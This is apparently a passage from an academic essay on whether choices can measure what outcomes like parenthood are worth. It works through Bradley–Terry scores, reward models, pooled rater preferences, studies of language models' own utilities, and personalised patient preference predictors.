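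A parent could also match her feelings to a sound, for example by saying that her joy when her son was born was as intense as a siren is loud. This would measure how intense her joy was, but not how much it was worth to her. Even if a siren sounds equally loud to two people, it might excite her son and ruin the evening of a parent who has just got a baby to sleep. To compare how much parenthood is worth to different people, researchers would need an anchor that is worth the same to them on average.

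Money is not a suitable anchor, because $100 is worth more to a poor parent than to a rich one. Moderately painful heat on the skin is a better candidate, since people's bodies respond to it in similar ways. But parents and childless people might differ in how much they mind pain, perhaps because childbirth has changed what some of the parents regard as bad. Researchers can't rule this out by measuring the temperature, and people might also differ in how much they enjoy other standards, such as a sweet drink or a piece of music.

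## What AI systems learn about value from choices

People usually find it easier to choose between two things than to rate either of them, and a choice doesn't depend on how they use a rating scale. Many AI systems therefore learn from choices. Chatbot developers ask raters which of two answers is better, and streaming services record which film a subscriber picks. A program can turn such choices into a score for each option. The scores depend on how consistently people choose as well as on how strongly they prefer one option to another, so they can't be read directly as utilities.

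### From choices to scores

The most common method is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a score s and assumes that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If the scores are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. A's lead is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

Suppose a woman picked a concert over a film on 75 of 100 evenings, and a film over a lecture on 80 of another 100. The odds are 3 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the concert's score is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above the film's, and the film's is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 above the lecture's. If the lecture scores 0, the film scores 1.39 and the concert 2.48. The model then predicts odds of 12 to 1 for the concert over the lecture, or about 92 evenings in 100. If she picks the concert on only 70, no set of scores fits all three pairs, and the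 model is wrong about her. With thousands of options, a program searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions. The zero point is therefore as arbitrary as it is for utilities.

Doubling every score does change the predictions. The concert's odds over the film would rise from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, and she would pick it 90% of the time instead of 75%. So the choices determine a unit, which utilities lack. However, this unit comes from how noisy her choices are. Suppose her utilities are u and she chooses A with a chance of

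1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)) / t))

where t is larger the more erratically she chooses. The program sees only the choices, so the differences between its scores are differences in u divided by t.

| Chooser | Utility gap | Noise t | Score gap | Picks the concert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman, when tired | 11 | 10 | 1.1 | 75% |
| The woman, when alert | 11 | 5 | 2.2 | 90% |
| A friend | 5.5 | 5 | 1.1 | 75% |

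When she is alert, the score gap doubles, although the concert is worth no more to her. Compared with her when she is tired, her friend cares half as much about the difference but chooses more consistently, so the two get the same score gap. The table assumes that their utilities are comparable, which we can't infer from their choices. Stipulating that everyone's choices are equally noisy would give people a common unit much like Edgeworth's just-noticeable difference. It would have the same weakness, because people can reliably prefer something without caring about it much.

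The method also fails when people always make the same choice. If someone picks the concert on all 100 evenings, the odds are infinite, and a larger estimated gap in value always fits the choices better. Nearly everyone would always choose $20 over $10, and a healthy year over a year in agony. These choices alone cannot show which preference is stronger.

### Reward models and inferred rewards

Developers train a reward model to score outputs, using people's choices between them. For a chatbot, they show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The reward model scores both answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a probability that the rater would prefer the chosen answer. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the model gives the chosen answer a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1, the probability is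 73% and the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant can be different for every prompt. A poem that scores 5 may be worth less to its reader than medical advice that scores 3 is to a patient. The chatbot can still use the scores to pick the better of two poems written for the same prompt, but they don't measure how much people value poems or medical advice.

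Other systems infer rewards from what people do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a commuter can walk to her office through a park or along the high street, and always takes the park. A program might explain this with a reward of 3 for reaching the park, 2 for reaching the high street, and 1 for going on to the office from either. The park route then totals 4 and the high street route 3. But rewards of 13 for reaching the park and −9 for leaving it also add up to 4, so they explain her commute equally well. If she could end her walk in the park, the first set of rewards predicts that she would still go on to the office, for a total of 4 instead of 3, while the second predicts that she would stay, for 13 instead of 4.

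Watching more of the same commutes would not show which explanation is right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) identifies which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data, for several kinds of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what we want to know. Both explanations predict the commute perfectly, but to learn how much the commuter values the park, we would need to see her make other choices.

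### When many people supply the choices

Developers rarely have enough choices from one person, so they pool choices from many people. Suppose 60 raters prefer answer X and 40 prefer answer Y. If each rater always picks the answer they prefer, X wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. The result would be the same even if the 60 barely cared and the 40 found X deeply offensive.

Noise in people's choices partly shows how strong their preferences are, because people with a weak preference more often pick the answer they like less. In the next table, all raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and we assume that one point is worth the same to everyone.

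| X's lead for each of the 60 | Y's lead for each of the 40 | Choices for X | Total gain from X | Total gain from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 33% | 12 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | 54% | 120 | 160 |
| 2 | 50 | 53% | 120 | 2,000 |

In the first row, Y wins because the majority is nearly indifferent. In the other two rows, X wins even though Y would do more good in total. Raising the minority's stake from 4 points to 50 hardly changes the result, because people who already pick Y 98% of the time can't pick it much more often.

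With more than two answers, the ranking also depends on which answers are in the data. Suppose the 60 raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. If every rater compares every pair, X wins 120 of its 200 comparisons and Y wins 140, because everyone prefers Y to Z. So Y gets a higher score than X, even though 60% of raters prefer X to Y. If the developers dropped Z, X would come first again.

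Counting wins in this way is a voting rule called the Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that standard training on pooled choices in effect follows this rule when raters differ in ways the data do not record. They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so developers can at least see where raters disagree.

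In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much welfare can be lost by pooling people's choices. They use the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a training method delivers. In their model, each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a number β that is larger the more reliably people pick what they prefer. For large β, the best ratio any method can guarantee is about β/2, which Nash learning from human feedback achieves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a chatbot with a reward model, has a ratio of at least about β. When training also keeps the chatbot close to its original version, this second ratio can grow exponentially with β or have no upper limit, depending on which pairs the raters compare. These are worst cases, so the usual loss may be much smaller.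 The analysis also has to assume a common unit of utility, since people's utilities can't be averaged without one.

Asking for ratings instead of choices does not solve the problem, even though a rater could give an offensive answer 0 out of 100, because raters can use the same scale differently. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) explains how this affects the standard way to compare programs that generate text, which is to average people's ratings of samples. One rater may give scores between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. If they rate different programs, the second rater's program will look far better.

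Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that standardising each rater's scores does not necessarily solve this either. Their argument relies on Boutilier's condition that raters share the same best and worst outcomes. Translation might meet this condition, because raters can see a correct translation and an incorrect one, but stories can't, because there are too many ways for a story to be good, and the same is probably true of lives.

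They also show that averages of ratings from 1 to 5 can misrepresent even one person's preferences. Suppose she values each text somewhere from 0 to 5 and rounds up to get her rating. Every text by the first program is worth 2.9 to her, so she rates them all 3. Half the texts by the second are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, so she rates them 3 and 4. The first program's texts are worth more to her on average (2.9 versus 2.6), but the second program's get a higher average rating (3.5 versus 3). This can happen only when the two programs' average values are less than a point apart, as they often are in practice.

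To test an alternative, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked people to compare stories by humans and by four versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Based on earlier research, they expected five results, such as people preferring each larger version to the next smaller one. Average ratings on a five-point scale confirmed two of the five. All five held when people instead read samples from two sources and estimated how likely they were to prefer one source to the other. Unlike ratings, probabilities have the same meaning for everyone, so averaging them makes sense. But they don't show how much anyone cares, so the average can hide a minority's strong preference, as pooled choices do.

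### Choosing between whole lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues tested whether a language model has learned from human writing what people in general want from life. Before chatbots were in wide use, a research assistant wrote 28 life stories, most three to five paragraphs long. Each covers a person's work, income, family, friends, hobbies and death. For each comparison, a program varied several details at random. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and income was up to a third above or below what was typical for the job. Some versions added a sentence about hardship at work or good health.

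A sample of 2,907 Americans read pairs of stories in March and April 2025 and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?", making 29,748 choices in total. The sample was weighted to match the population by age, gender, race, education and income. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model when the paper was written, chose between the same pairs, in one version immediately and in another after reasoning. The human results were still unpublished, so the model could not have memorised them.

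The table shows how often each predictor agrees with a person's choice. The model's rates are converted from the published correlations.

| Predictor | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% |
| Estimate for a model that always knew what most people prefer | 69% |
| The same person's choice four weeks apart | 74% |

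People predict each other poorly partly because their answers are noisy. They chose as if 30% of their answers were random, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 when it answered immediately and 6% after reasoning. After removing this noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that about 80% of people prefer the same story in an average pair. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answers immediately and 92% after reasoning, though with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

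GPT-5.4 is close to the limit for a system that gives everyone the same answer. Under the study's model of noise, a system that knew each person's real preference would agree with about 85% of choices, because it would match the 70% that are not random and half of the 30% that are. Telling GPT-5.4 a respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children did not meaningfully improve its results, even when it also had the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as work and risk.

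### Values stated in income

Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimated how much income people would give up for other things by dividing each detail's effect on choices by the effect of income. In an invented example, lengthening a life by 1% raises the chance of choosing it by 0.6 percentage points, and raising income by 1% raises it by 0.2, so a 1% longer life is worth 3% more income. If a fifth of the choices were random, the two effects would shrink to 0.48 and 0.16, but their ratio would still be 3. The unit of the scores is arbitrary because it depends on noise, and dividing by the effect of income removes it.

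GPT-5.4's valuations of the stories as a whole, apart from the details that varied at random, were close to people's. When the model answered immediately, differences in people's valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in its own, and if people valued one story 10% more than another, the model's valuation was on average 10% higher too. When it reasoned first, they accounted for 58%. People's choices were consistent enough to test only two valuations of particular details. The differences below are calculated from the published estimates.

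| GPT-5.4's valuation compared with people's | Longer life | Avoiding hardship at work |
|---|---|---|
| Answering immediately | about 45% higher | about 30% lower |
| After reasoning | about 125% higher | about 75% higher |

Only the 125% error is statistically distinguishable from zero, but this is weak support for the model because the estimates are so imprecise that even a 75% error could be chance. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but apparently worse at weighing a longer life against income. Expected-utility calculations require the second skill, so predicting choices well doesn't guarantee good value estimates.

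Like Ana's 0.75, a value stated in income is a ratio within one person's preferences. Suppose a person's utility is

a × (ln(income) + 3 × ln(length of life))

The 3 comes from her choices, but *a* can be any positive number, because it multiplies both parts equally. Suppose a rich person who earns $200,000 and a poor person who earns $20,000 both have a 3 in this formula. A 1% longer life is then worth about $6,000 a year to the rich person and $600 to the poor one. That doesn't show that the rich person would gain ten times as much from it, since a dollar usually matters more to someone who has few. Both amounts are 3% of income, but that doesn't show that the two would gain equally, because *a* could be much larger for one of them. Their choices therefore don't support adding up dollars, which favours the rich, or adding up percentages, which counts the two people equally.

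Someone deciding for herself doesn't need such a rule. She knows roughly what a 10% rise in income would mean to her, so a value expressed in income gives her a familiar comparison, provided her tastes resemble those of the people in the data. But she can't learn from the study what parenthood is worth. Every story includes whether its protagonist had children, but the 28 stories also differ in jobs, marriages and everything else, so Abdel Haq and colleagues cannot separate the effect of having children.

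### A language model's own choices

The same mathematics can describe a language model's own preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because a model that is indifferent between two options often picks the same letter, such as A, whichever option it labels.

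They fitted utilities with a relative of the Bradley–Terry model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns a number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and 1 becoming 84%. If the means are 3 and 1 and both variances are 2, the input to Φ is 2/√4 = 1, so the model should choose x 84% of the time. Adding 100 to both means doesn't change the difference between them, so the input is still 1. Doubling the means and quadrupling the variances gives 4/√16, which is also 1. So the zero and the unit are again arbitrary, and researchers have to fix them by convention.

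In the later conference version of the paper, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues report that utilities fitted to some of GPT-4o's choices predicted 92% of its other choices. The same method predicted 50% of the choices of a program that answered at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. The gambles matter because choices between guaranteed outcomes do not by themselves show that the fitted utilities work for decisions under risk.

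To compare models, Mazeika and colleagues treated each one's utilities as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between lists. This measure is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, so the unit of each model's scale doesn't affect it. The position of zero does, so the lists need a common centre, such as an average of 0. Larger models had more similar utilities. This shows that their preferences followed a similar pattern, but two models could have a similarity of 1 even if one had much stronger preferences.

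The most controversial results are exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

utility = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), where b₁ and b₂ are their values of b. With a = 1 and a difference of 2.3 in b, ten lives in one country count as much as one in the other. The paper reports a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life for GPT-4o. These rates do not need anchors because they are ratios within one system's preferences and stay the same if all its utilities are rescaled.

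Critics dispute what the rates mean. The question is which of two states of the world is preferable, and the options mention only the people who survive. A model could read them as two pieces of news instead of a choice about who dies. When a reader reran the experiment with the released code but stated the deaths under each option, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. The original wording does say that the people would otherwise have died, which suggests a choice between the groups. But if the result reflects a settled view of what lives are worth, it should not depend on whether the deaths are spelled out.

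Mazeika and colleagues did test other wordings and seven languages, and found that the utilities correlated strongly across them. This is weaker evidence that the exchange rates are stable, because the formula magnifies small changes. If a new wording halved the difference in b from 2.3 to 1.15, the rate would fall from 10 to about 3, although the utilities of the outcomes might still correlate almost perfectly. The experiment also recorded only answers to short hypothetical questions, so it is weak evidence of what GPT-4o would do if lives depended on its choice.

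In the same paper, the researchers also tried to replace a model's preferences with more acceptable ones. For each question, a language model played six citizens with profiles from US census data, and the researchers trained a smaller model to match their votes. The smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73% to 91%. The training targets were shares of votes, so five citizens with a weak preference would count for more than one citizen with a very strong preference.

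### What choices leave out

Villiger discusses four limits on learning preferences from choices. One, raised by Sharadin, is that a system can change the preferences it is supposed to predict. Villiger adds that this can happen even when a streaming service user sensibly accepts a fairly good recommendation because searching for a better film would take too long. If she grows fonder of that type of film, the record will show that she freely chose such films and enjoyed them more and more, but not what she would have liked under a different system.

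His second limit, that dissimilar options are hard to compare, seems less serious. Researchers can ask people to choose between options they rarely face together in everyday life, as they did for the life stories. A scoring model can also link options that nobody has compared directly. If people choose between a film and a walk, and between a walk and cleaning the bathroom, the scores imply a preference between the film and cleaning the bathroom. However, people may answer hypothetical questions differently from how they would act, and the implied preference is only as accurate as the model.

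The third limit concerns options that are on a par, which means that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Villiger gives the example of someone for whom tennis and football are on a par. If she commits to tennis and keeps choosing it, a program will infer that she prefers it. If she drifts between the two, it will infer that she is indifferent. He worries that a system that makes this mistake could hide from people that the decision is theirs to make, especially when they choose between careers, where he thinks parity is common.

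Choices may reveal parity in the second case. Someone who is indifferent should switch to tennis if it comes with £5, because a small bonus breaks a tie. If the sports are on a par, £5 may make no difference, and she will go on drifting between them. No set of scores can fit this pattern exactly, since football would have to score the same as both tennis alone and tennis with £5, although she prefers tennis with the £5. Noise could easily hide such a small effect. Some of the people who changed their minds about the life stories after four weeks may also have been choosing between lives that were on a par for them, but the study would count their answers as random.

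People can't reveal the value of an outcome they know too little about. This is the last of Villiger's limits and the most serious for transformative choices. If 90 out of 100 people choose to have a child, a Bradley–Terry model will put parenthood ahead by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, but the score may reflect only what those people expected, what their families wanted or what their friends were doing.

This applies to choices people make before they have the experience. Parents who decide whether to have a second child already know a good deal about what raising one is like, as do parents who say whether they would make the same choice again. Their choices and answers are better evidence than the choices of people without children, but a second child changes a family less than a first, and parents may find it hard to say, or even think, that they would rather not have had a child they love.

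## Predicting one person's values from personal data

GPT-5.4's score on the life stories was close to the best possible for a system that gives everyone the same answer. Someone deciding whether to become a parent also wants to know how she differs from most people, and a system needs information about her to predict that. Bioethicists have described such systems in some detail because doctors often have to treat patients who can no longer say what they want.

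### From similar patients to one patient

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted to go on living. Medical knowledge can't settle this. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a 2026 review, notes that there is often no single best treatment, and that the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. Relatives try to choose as the patient would have, but Earp and colleagues say that relatives guess only slightly better than chance when the clinically right treatment is unclear.

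In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and relevant experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would learn how treatment choices relate to the other answers. Staff could then enter an unconscious patient's details and get a probability, such as a 70% chance that she would refuse tube feeding. The contest to forecast reoffending worked the same way, except that its models predicted arrests instead of stated choices.

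Critics say this threatens the patient's autonomy. As Marchegiani's *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) puts the worry, a patient's own values should guide her treatment, not correlations with race, age or social class. S may also be unusual for a woman of her age. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised predictor, which could learn from:

- her emails, blog and social media posts, recorded conversations with doctors and past treatment decisions;
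- her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments;
- her choices in experiments that make her trade one consideration against another;
- what relatives and friends say about her wishes.

Developers would adapt a language model to S by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on text by or about her. The model keeps its general command of language, but its output starts to reflect her views and reasons. Developers can give a medical questionnaire more weight than a shopping history by repeating it more often during training. They could also start from a model already trained on population surveys, so the personalised predictor doesn't have to replace Rid and Wendler's.

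The finished system would predict which treatment S would want and how she would want others to decide for her, including how much say her family should have. It would also estimate how certain she is and how strong each preference is. Estimating strength would not require anchors, because the system would compare S's preferences only with one another, not with anyone else's.

Earp and colleagues knew of no such system when they wrote. They relied on evidence that language models could imitate particular philosophers' writing and predict people's film ratings, but conceded that going from films to life-or-death decisions is "no small leap."

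### Tests on treatment choices

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first predictor of this kind built with machine learning. It used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data that hospitals usually have on record, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The best was 70.6% accurate, similar to or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy in other research.

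Even the demographic model predicted more accurately than the partners, so living with someone doesn't guarantee that you know what they want in an emergency. But an accuracy of 70.6% is hard to judge without knowing how often a program would be right if it gave everyone the most common answer.

The test of GPT-4 on 50 synthetic cancer patients used each patient's own choices instead. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that after seeing 28 of a patient's choices between two treatments, GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of another 20. When the number of examples varied, accuracy rose from 53% with five, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

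A conference poster, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), also found that GPT-4 could predict individual patients' preferences to some extent, though its performance could be sensitive to how the prompt was worded. GPT-4 rated its own confidence at 75.6 after one example and about 79 after three or five. These ratings are useful only if they are calibrated, and the poster leaves calibration to further work. Earp and colleagues warn that language models can sound equally confident whether or not they have good grounds.

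Participants in these tests were well enough to answer hypothetical questions and might have chosen differently in a real emergency, so none of the tests shows what an unconscious patient would have wanted.

### Simulating a thousand people

Researchers can test predictions more thoroughly on people who can answer. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. They also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, test and games.

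To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model material about that person and told it to answer as the person would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers withheld the participant's answer to each question they tested and removed questions that overlapped substantially with other questions or with the interview. The table shows how often each method matched the participant's actual answers on the General Social Survey.

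| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Predictions from the interview and survey together were 12.4 points more accurate than those from demographics, which closes about two-thirds of the gap between demographic predictions and people's consistency in their own answers. Much less interview material would also have helped, since removing a random 80% of each interview lowered the accuracy of interview-based simulations only to 67.1%.

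Earlier reports of this research gave a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency on retest, not the share of answers the simulations got right. On the current numbers, the best simulations score 72.8 / 79.5, or about 92%. For comparison, giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3 / 79.5, or about 75%.

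Park and colleagues also checked whether their simulations captured the individual, repeating tests from Peng and colleagues' study of digital twins, which are models set up to stand in for particular people. Simulations from demographics agreed with the person 61% of the time but with a simulation that had no information about the person 75% of the time, so a twin built from a few demographic facts mostly reflects people in general. With the interview and survey, agreement with the person rose to 73% and agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64%.

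The personal material did not help with the money games, which included deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulations stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when they have something to gain. This is a concern for estimating utilities because the games, unlike most of the survey questions, required people to trade one good against another.

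The study also tested attitudes that people already had. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. A childless person may say a lot in an interview about how she feels about children, but she can't report how she finds being a parent.

### Villiger's dilemma

Villiger thinks a personalised predictor would face a dilemma. It could use data on how often Ben watches baby videos and what he writes about parenthood in his messages. But these data don't imply any value for parenthood without a generalisation, such as "the more someone watches baby videos, the more they will value parenthood". If the generalisation comes from other people, the predicted value is theirs rather than Ben's.

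A system can also generalise from one person's past. Someone who has always chosen vanilla over strawberry ice cream will probably do so again. Ben has never faced a choice like parenthood, but a system might find that the options he writes about most warmly usually turn out best for him. Villiger replies that this pattern reflects Ben's values for other things. If Ben can't know what parenthood would be worth to him, why should his writing predict it? So the system draws either on what similar people felt about parenthood or on what Ben feels about something else, and Villiger asks what to do when the two disagree.

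Facts about Ben, including what he writes, could predict the value of parenthood for him even if he can't work it out from them himself. Similarly, a blood test may predict how a patient will react to a drug even though she can't tell by introspection. A before-and-after study of parents, like the one that would test predictions from matching tastes, could show whether such predictions are accurate.

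A system can also use both sources at once. Park and colleagues tried something close to this by fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions it was then tested on.

| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Others' answers and the person's demographics | 62.2% |
| The person's interview and survey, without others' answers | 69.0% |
| Others' answers and the person's interview and survey | 75.2% |

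Combining other people's answers with the person's own interview and survey predicted better than either source alone. Other people's answers show how an opinion tends to relate to a person's other views, and the interview and survey show what those views are. The result suggests that the two sources complement each other, though the gain might be smaller for parenthood.

When they disagree, a statistician would give more weight to the one with smaller errors. Suppose the experience of parents like Ben implies a value of 8 on his scale, with a typical error of 1, and his values for other things imply 5, with a typical error of 2. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one over the squared error, so they are 1 and 0.25. The combined estimate is

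(1 × 8 + 0.25 × 5) / (1 + 0.25) = 7.4

Before-and-after studies could also supply the typical errors.

Villiger could reply that the prediction of 7.4 still depends on a reference class. He would be right, and he is also right to reject the stronger claim by Earp and colleagues that, with enough personal material, a patient need not resemble anyone else. Even the model in the middle row of the table had learned from a vast amount of other people's writing. But a prediction can depend on both other people and Ben's values. Two men with the same age, job and income would get the same number from their demographics, however different their values were. The combined prediction would change if Ben's values were different, so his values are part of the reason for the number. That seems to be most of what we could want from a forecast about something he has never experienced, though it would not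 satisfy Paul, who wants Ben to imagine what living that future would be like.

### Inferring values from other values

Using patterns in someone's messages is a crude way to infer an unfamiliar value from familiar ones. De Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes a better way in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He starts from the fact that people care about many more outcomes than they ever get to act on. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had a chance to show this by running away from one.

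People can still infer such values. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because it would threaten his health, which the cousin presumably values. People value many outcomes because they expect them to affect other outcomes they care about more. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, an observer can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid the flu.

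A program that learns rewards from behaviour might instead infer that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself. A utility function has a similar limitation, since it records how much she values being vaccinated but not why. Her reason matters when her circumstances change. If a pill offered the same protection, a system that modelled her reason correctly would predict that she would consider switching, but one that attributed her choice to enjoying injections would not.

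De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the value V of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + sum of Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake, and each xᵢ is something the person believes it affects. His simplest definition of impact can be rearranged as

Impact(o, x) = [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]

The impact is the change in the chance of x multiplied by how much x matters. Suppose Miriam thinks the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and avoiding flu is worth 50 to her. The impact is 0.06 × 50 = 3. If the injection is worth −1 because it hurts, being vaccinated is worth 2. If she were already immune, the impact would be 0 and being vaccinated would be worth −1.

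All these numbers are on Miriam's own scale, so the method does not need anchors to anyone else's. If the method worked for parenthood, Villiger's argument about interval scales would not apply. The next table shows the method applied to Ben, with invented figures.

| Effect | Chance without a child | Chance with a child | Worth to Ben | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping well | 80% | 30% | 6 | −3 |
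| Close family in old age | 40% | 80% | 10 | +4 |
| Promotion at work | 50% | 30% | 5 | −1 |

The three impacts add up to 0, so the value of parenthood depends entirely on r, what being a parent is worth to Ben for its own sake. Paul's argument is mainly about r. A system could list more effects, such as affection, pride and worry, and leave less to r. Paul and her critics disagree about how much would remain.

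The method also makes the strong assumption that the system knows the person's basic values and her beliefs about the world. De Font-Reaulx cites extensive evidence from neuroscience that brains compute expected values, but this does not show that a system could learn a person's basic values from the data it has. The formula also counts some effects twice when one causes another. If Ben values sleep partly because it helps him get promoted, the table counts part of the lost promotion in both rows.

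De Font-Reaulx asks, without answering, whether an AI system should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he thinks smoking is harmless. The question is easier for a forecast. If Ben wrongly believes that most babies sleep through the night, the method can use that belief to predict his present attitude to parenthood, but he would want an estimate based on how babies actually sleep.

De Font-Reaulx offers the method partly because statistics can't help with outcomes that have never happened. Billions of people have had children, so a system could combine the methods by working out the familiar effects from Ben's own values and estimating r from parents whose tastes match his. Nobody has shown that this would work, and the paper doesn't describe a working system.

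The scorpion example is also a problem for Villiger. De Font-Reaulx knows nothing specific about Macron's cousin and relies on what most people care about, generalising from a reference class of nearly all of humanity. Yet it would be odd to say that the prediction is not about the cousin's own values.

### Do people need to see the reasons?

Suppose a system with a good record predicts that parenthood would be worth 8 to Ben but can't explain the prediction. Critics of patient preference predictors think relying on such predictions, even accurate ones, does not respect a person's autonomy, because a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind their preferences. Starke and Jox (2024) likewise argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that digital twins do not respect patients' autonomy.

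Earp and colleagues reply that this holds machines to a higher standard than relatives. If S's husband correctly remembered that she would refuse tube feeding, few people would object that he didn't know her reasons. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either.

This is a good reply for S, who can no longer consider reasons, but Ben can, and he might find a mistake. If the system relied on all the baby videos he watched, he could point out that he was entertaining his nephew. The system's good record is still a reason to take the prediction seriously, but Ben needs to know whether he is an exception. An explanation could make the prediction more accurate and help him see the decision as his own.

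*From Weights to Words* (2026) tests a way for people to correct what a model infers about their values. The researchers fit a model to a person's choices between pairs of options, then use a language model to describe in words what the fitted model has inferred. In one condition, the person sees a statement about each of the three most important dimensions and affirms or removes it. Ben could use something similar to remove the inference that he loves babies. But people may affirm flattering statements that are false, so researchers should check whether the corrections improve predictions of choices the model hasn't seen.

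Looking at reasons and examples can also change what people want. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions on their behalf by working through care scenarios. Nine revised at least one preference in the process. Preferences about lifestyle stayed stable, but goals for care and the weight given to pain and cost varied more. A system trained only on the participants' first answers would have missed these revisions. Some participants may not have had a settled preference to predict until they thought about the scenarios.

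### When the person's values change

Other preferences change only with experience. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. It warns that a system may predict what a person now wants for a future illness rather than what she will want once she is ill. For example, a healthy man may say he would never accept a ventilator, then want to stay on one when he needs it.

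A better system might also predict the change. Villiger considers a "digital twin plus parenthood", a model of Ben that developers would alter to reflect how having a child would change him. Ben could chat with it to get used to the person he might become. Villiger thinks this is far from feasible, partly because the effect of parenthood depends on the particular child. He also doubts it would help Ben more than talking to a real parent who used to be much like Ben.

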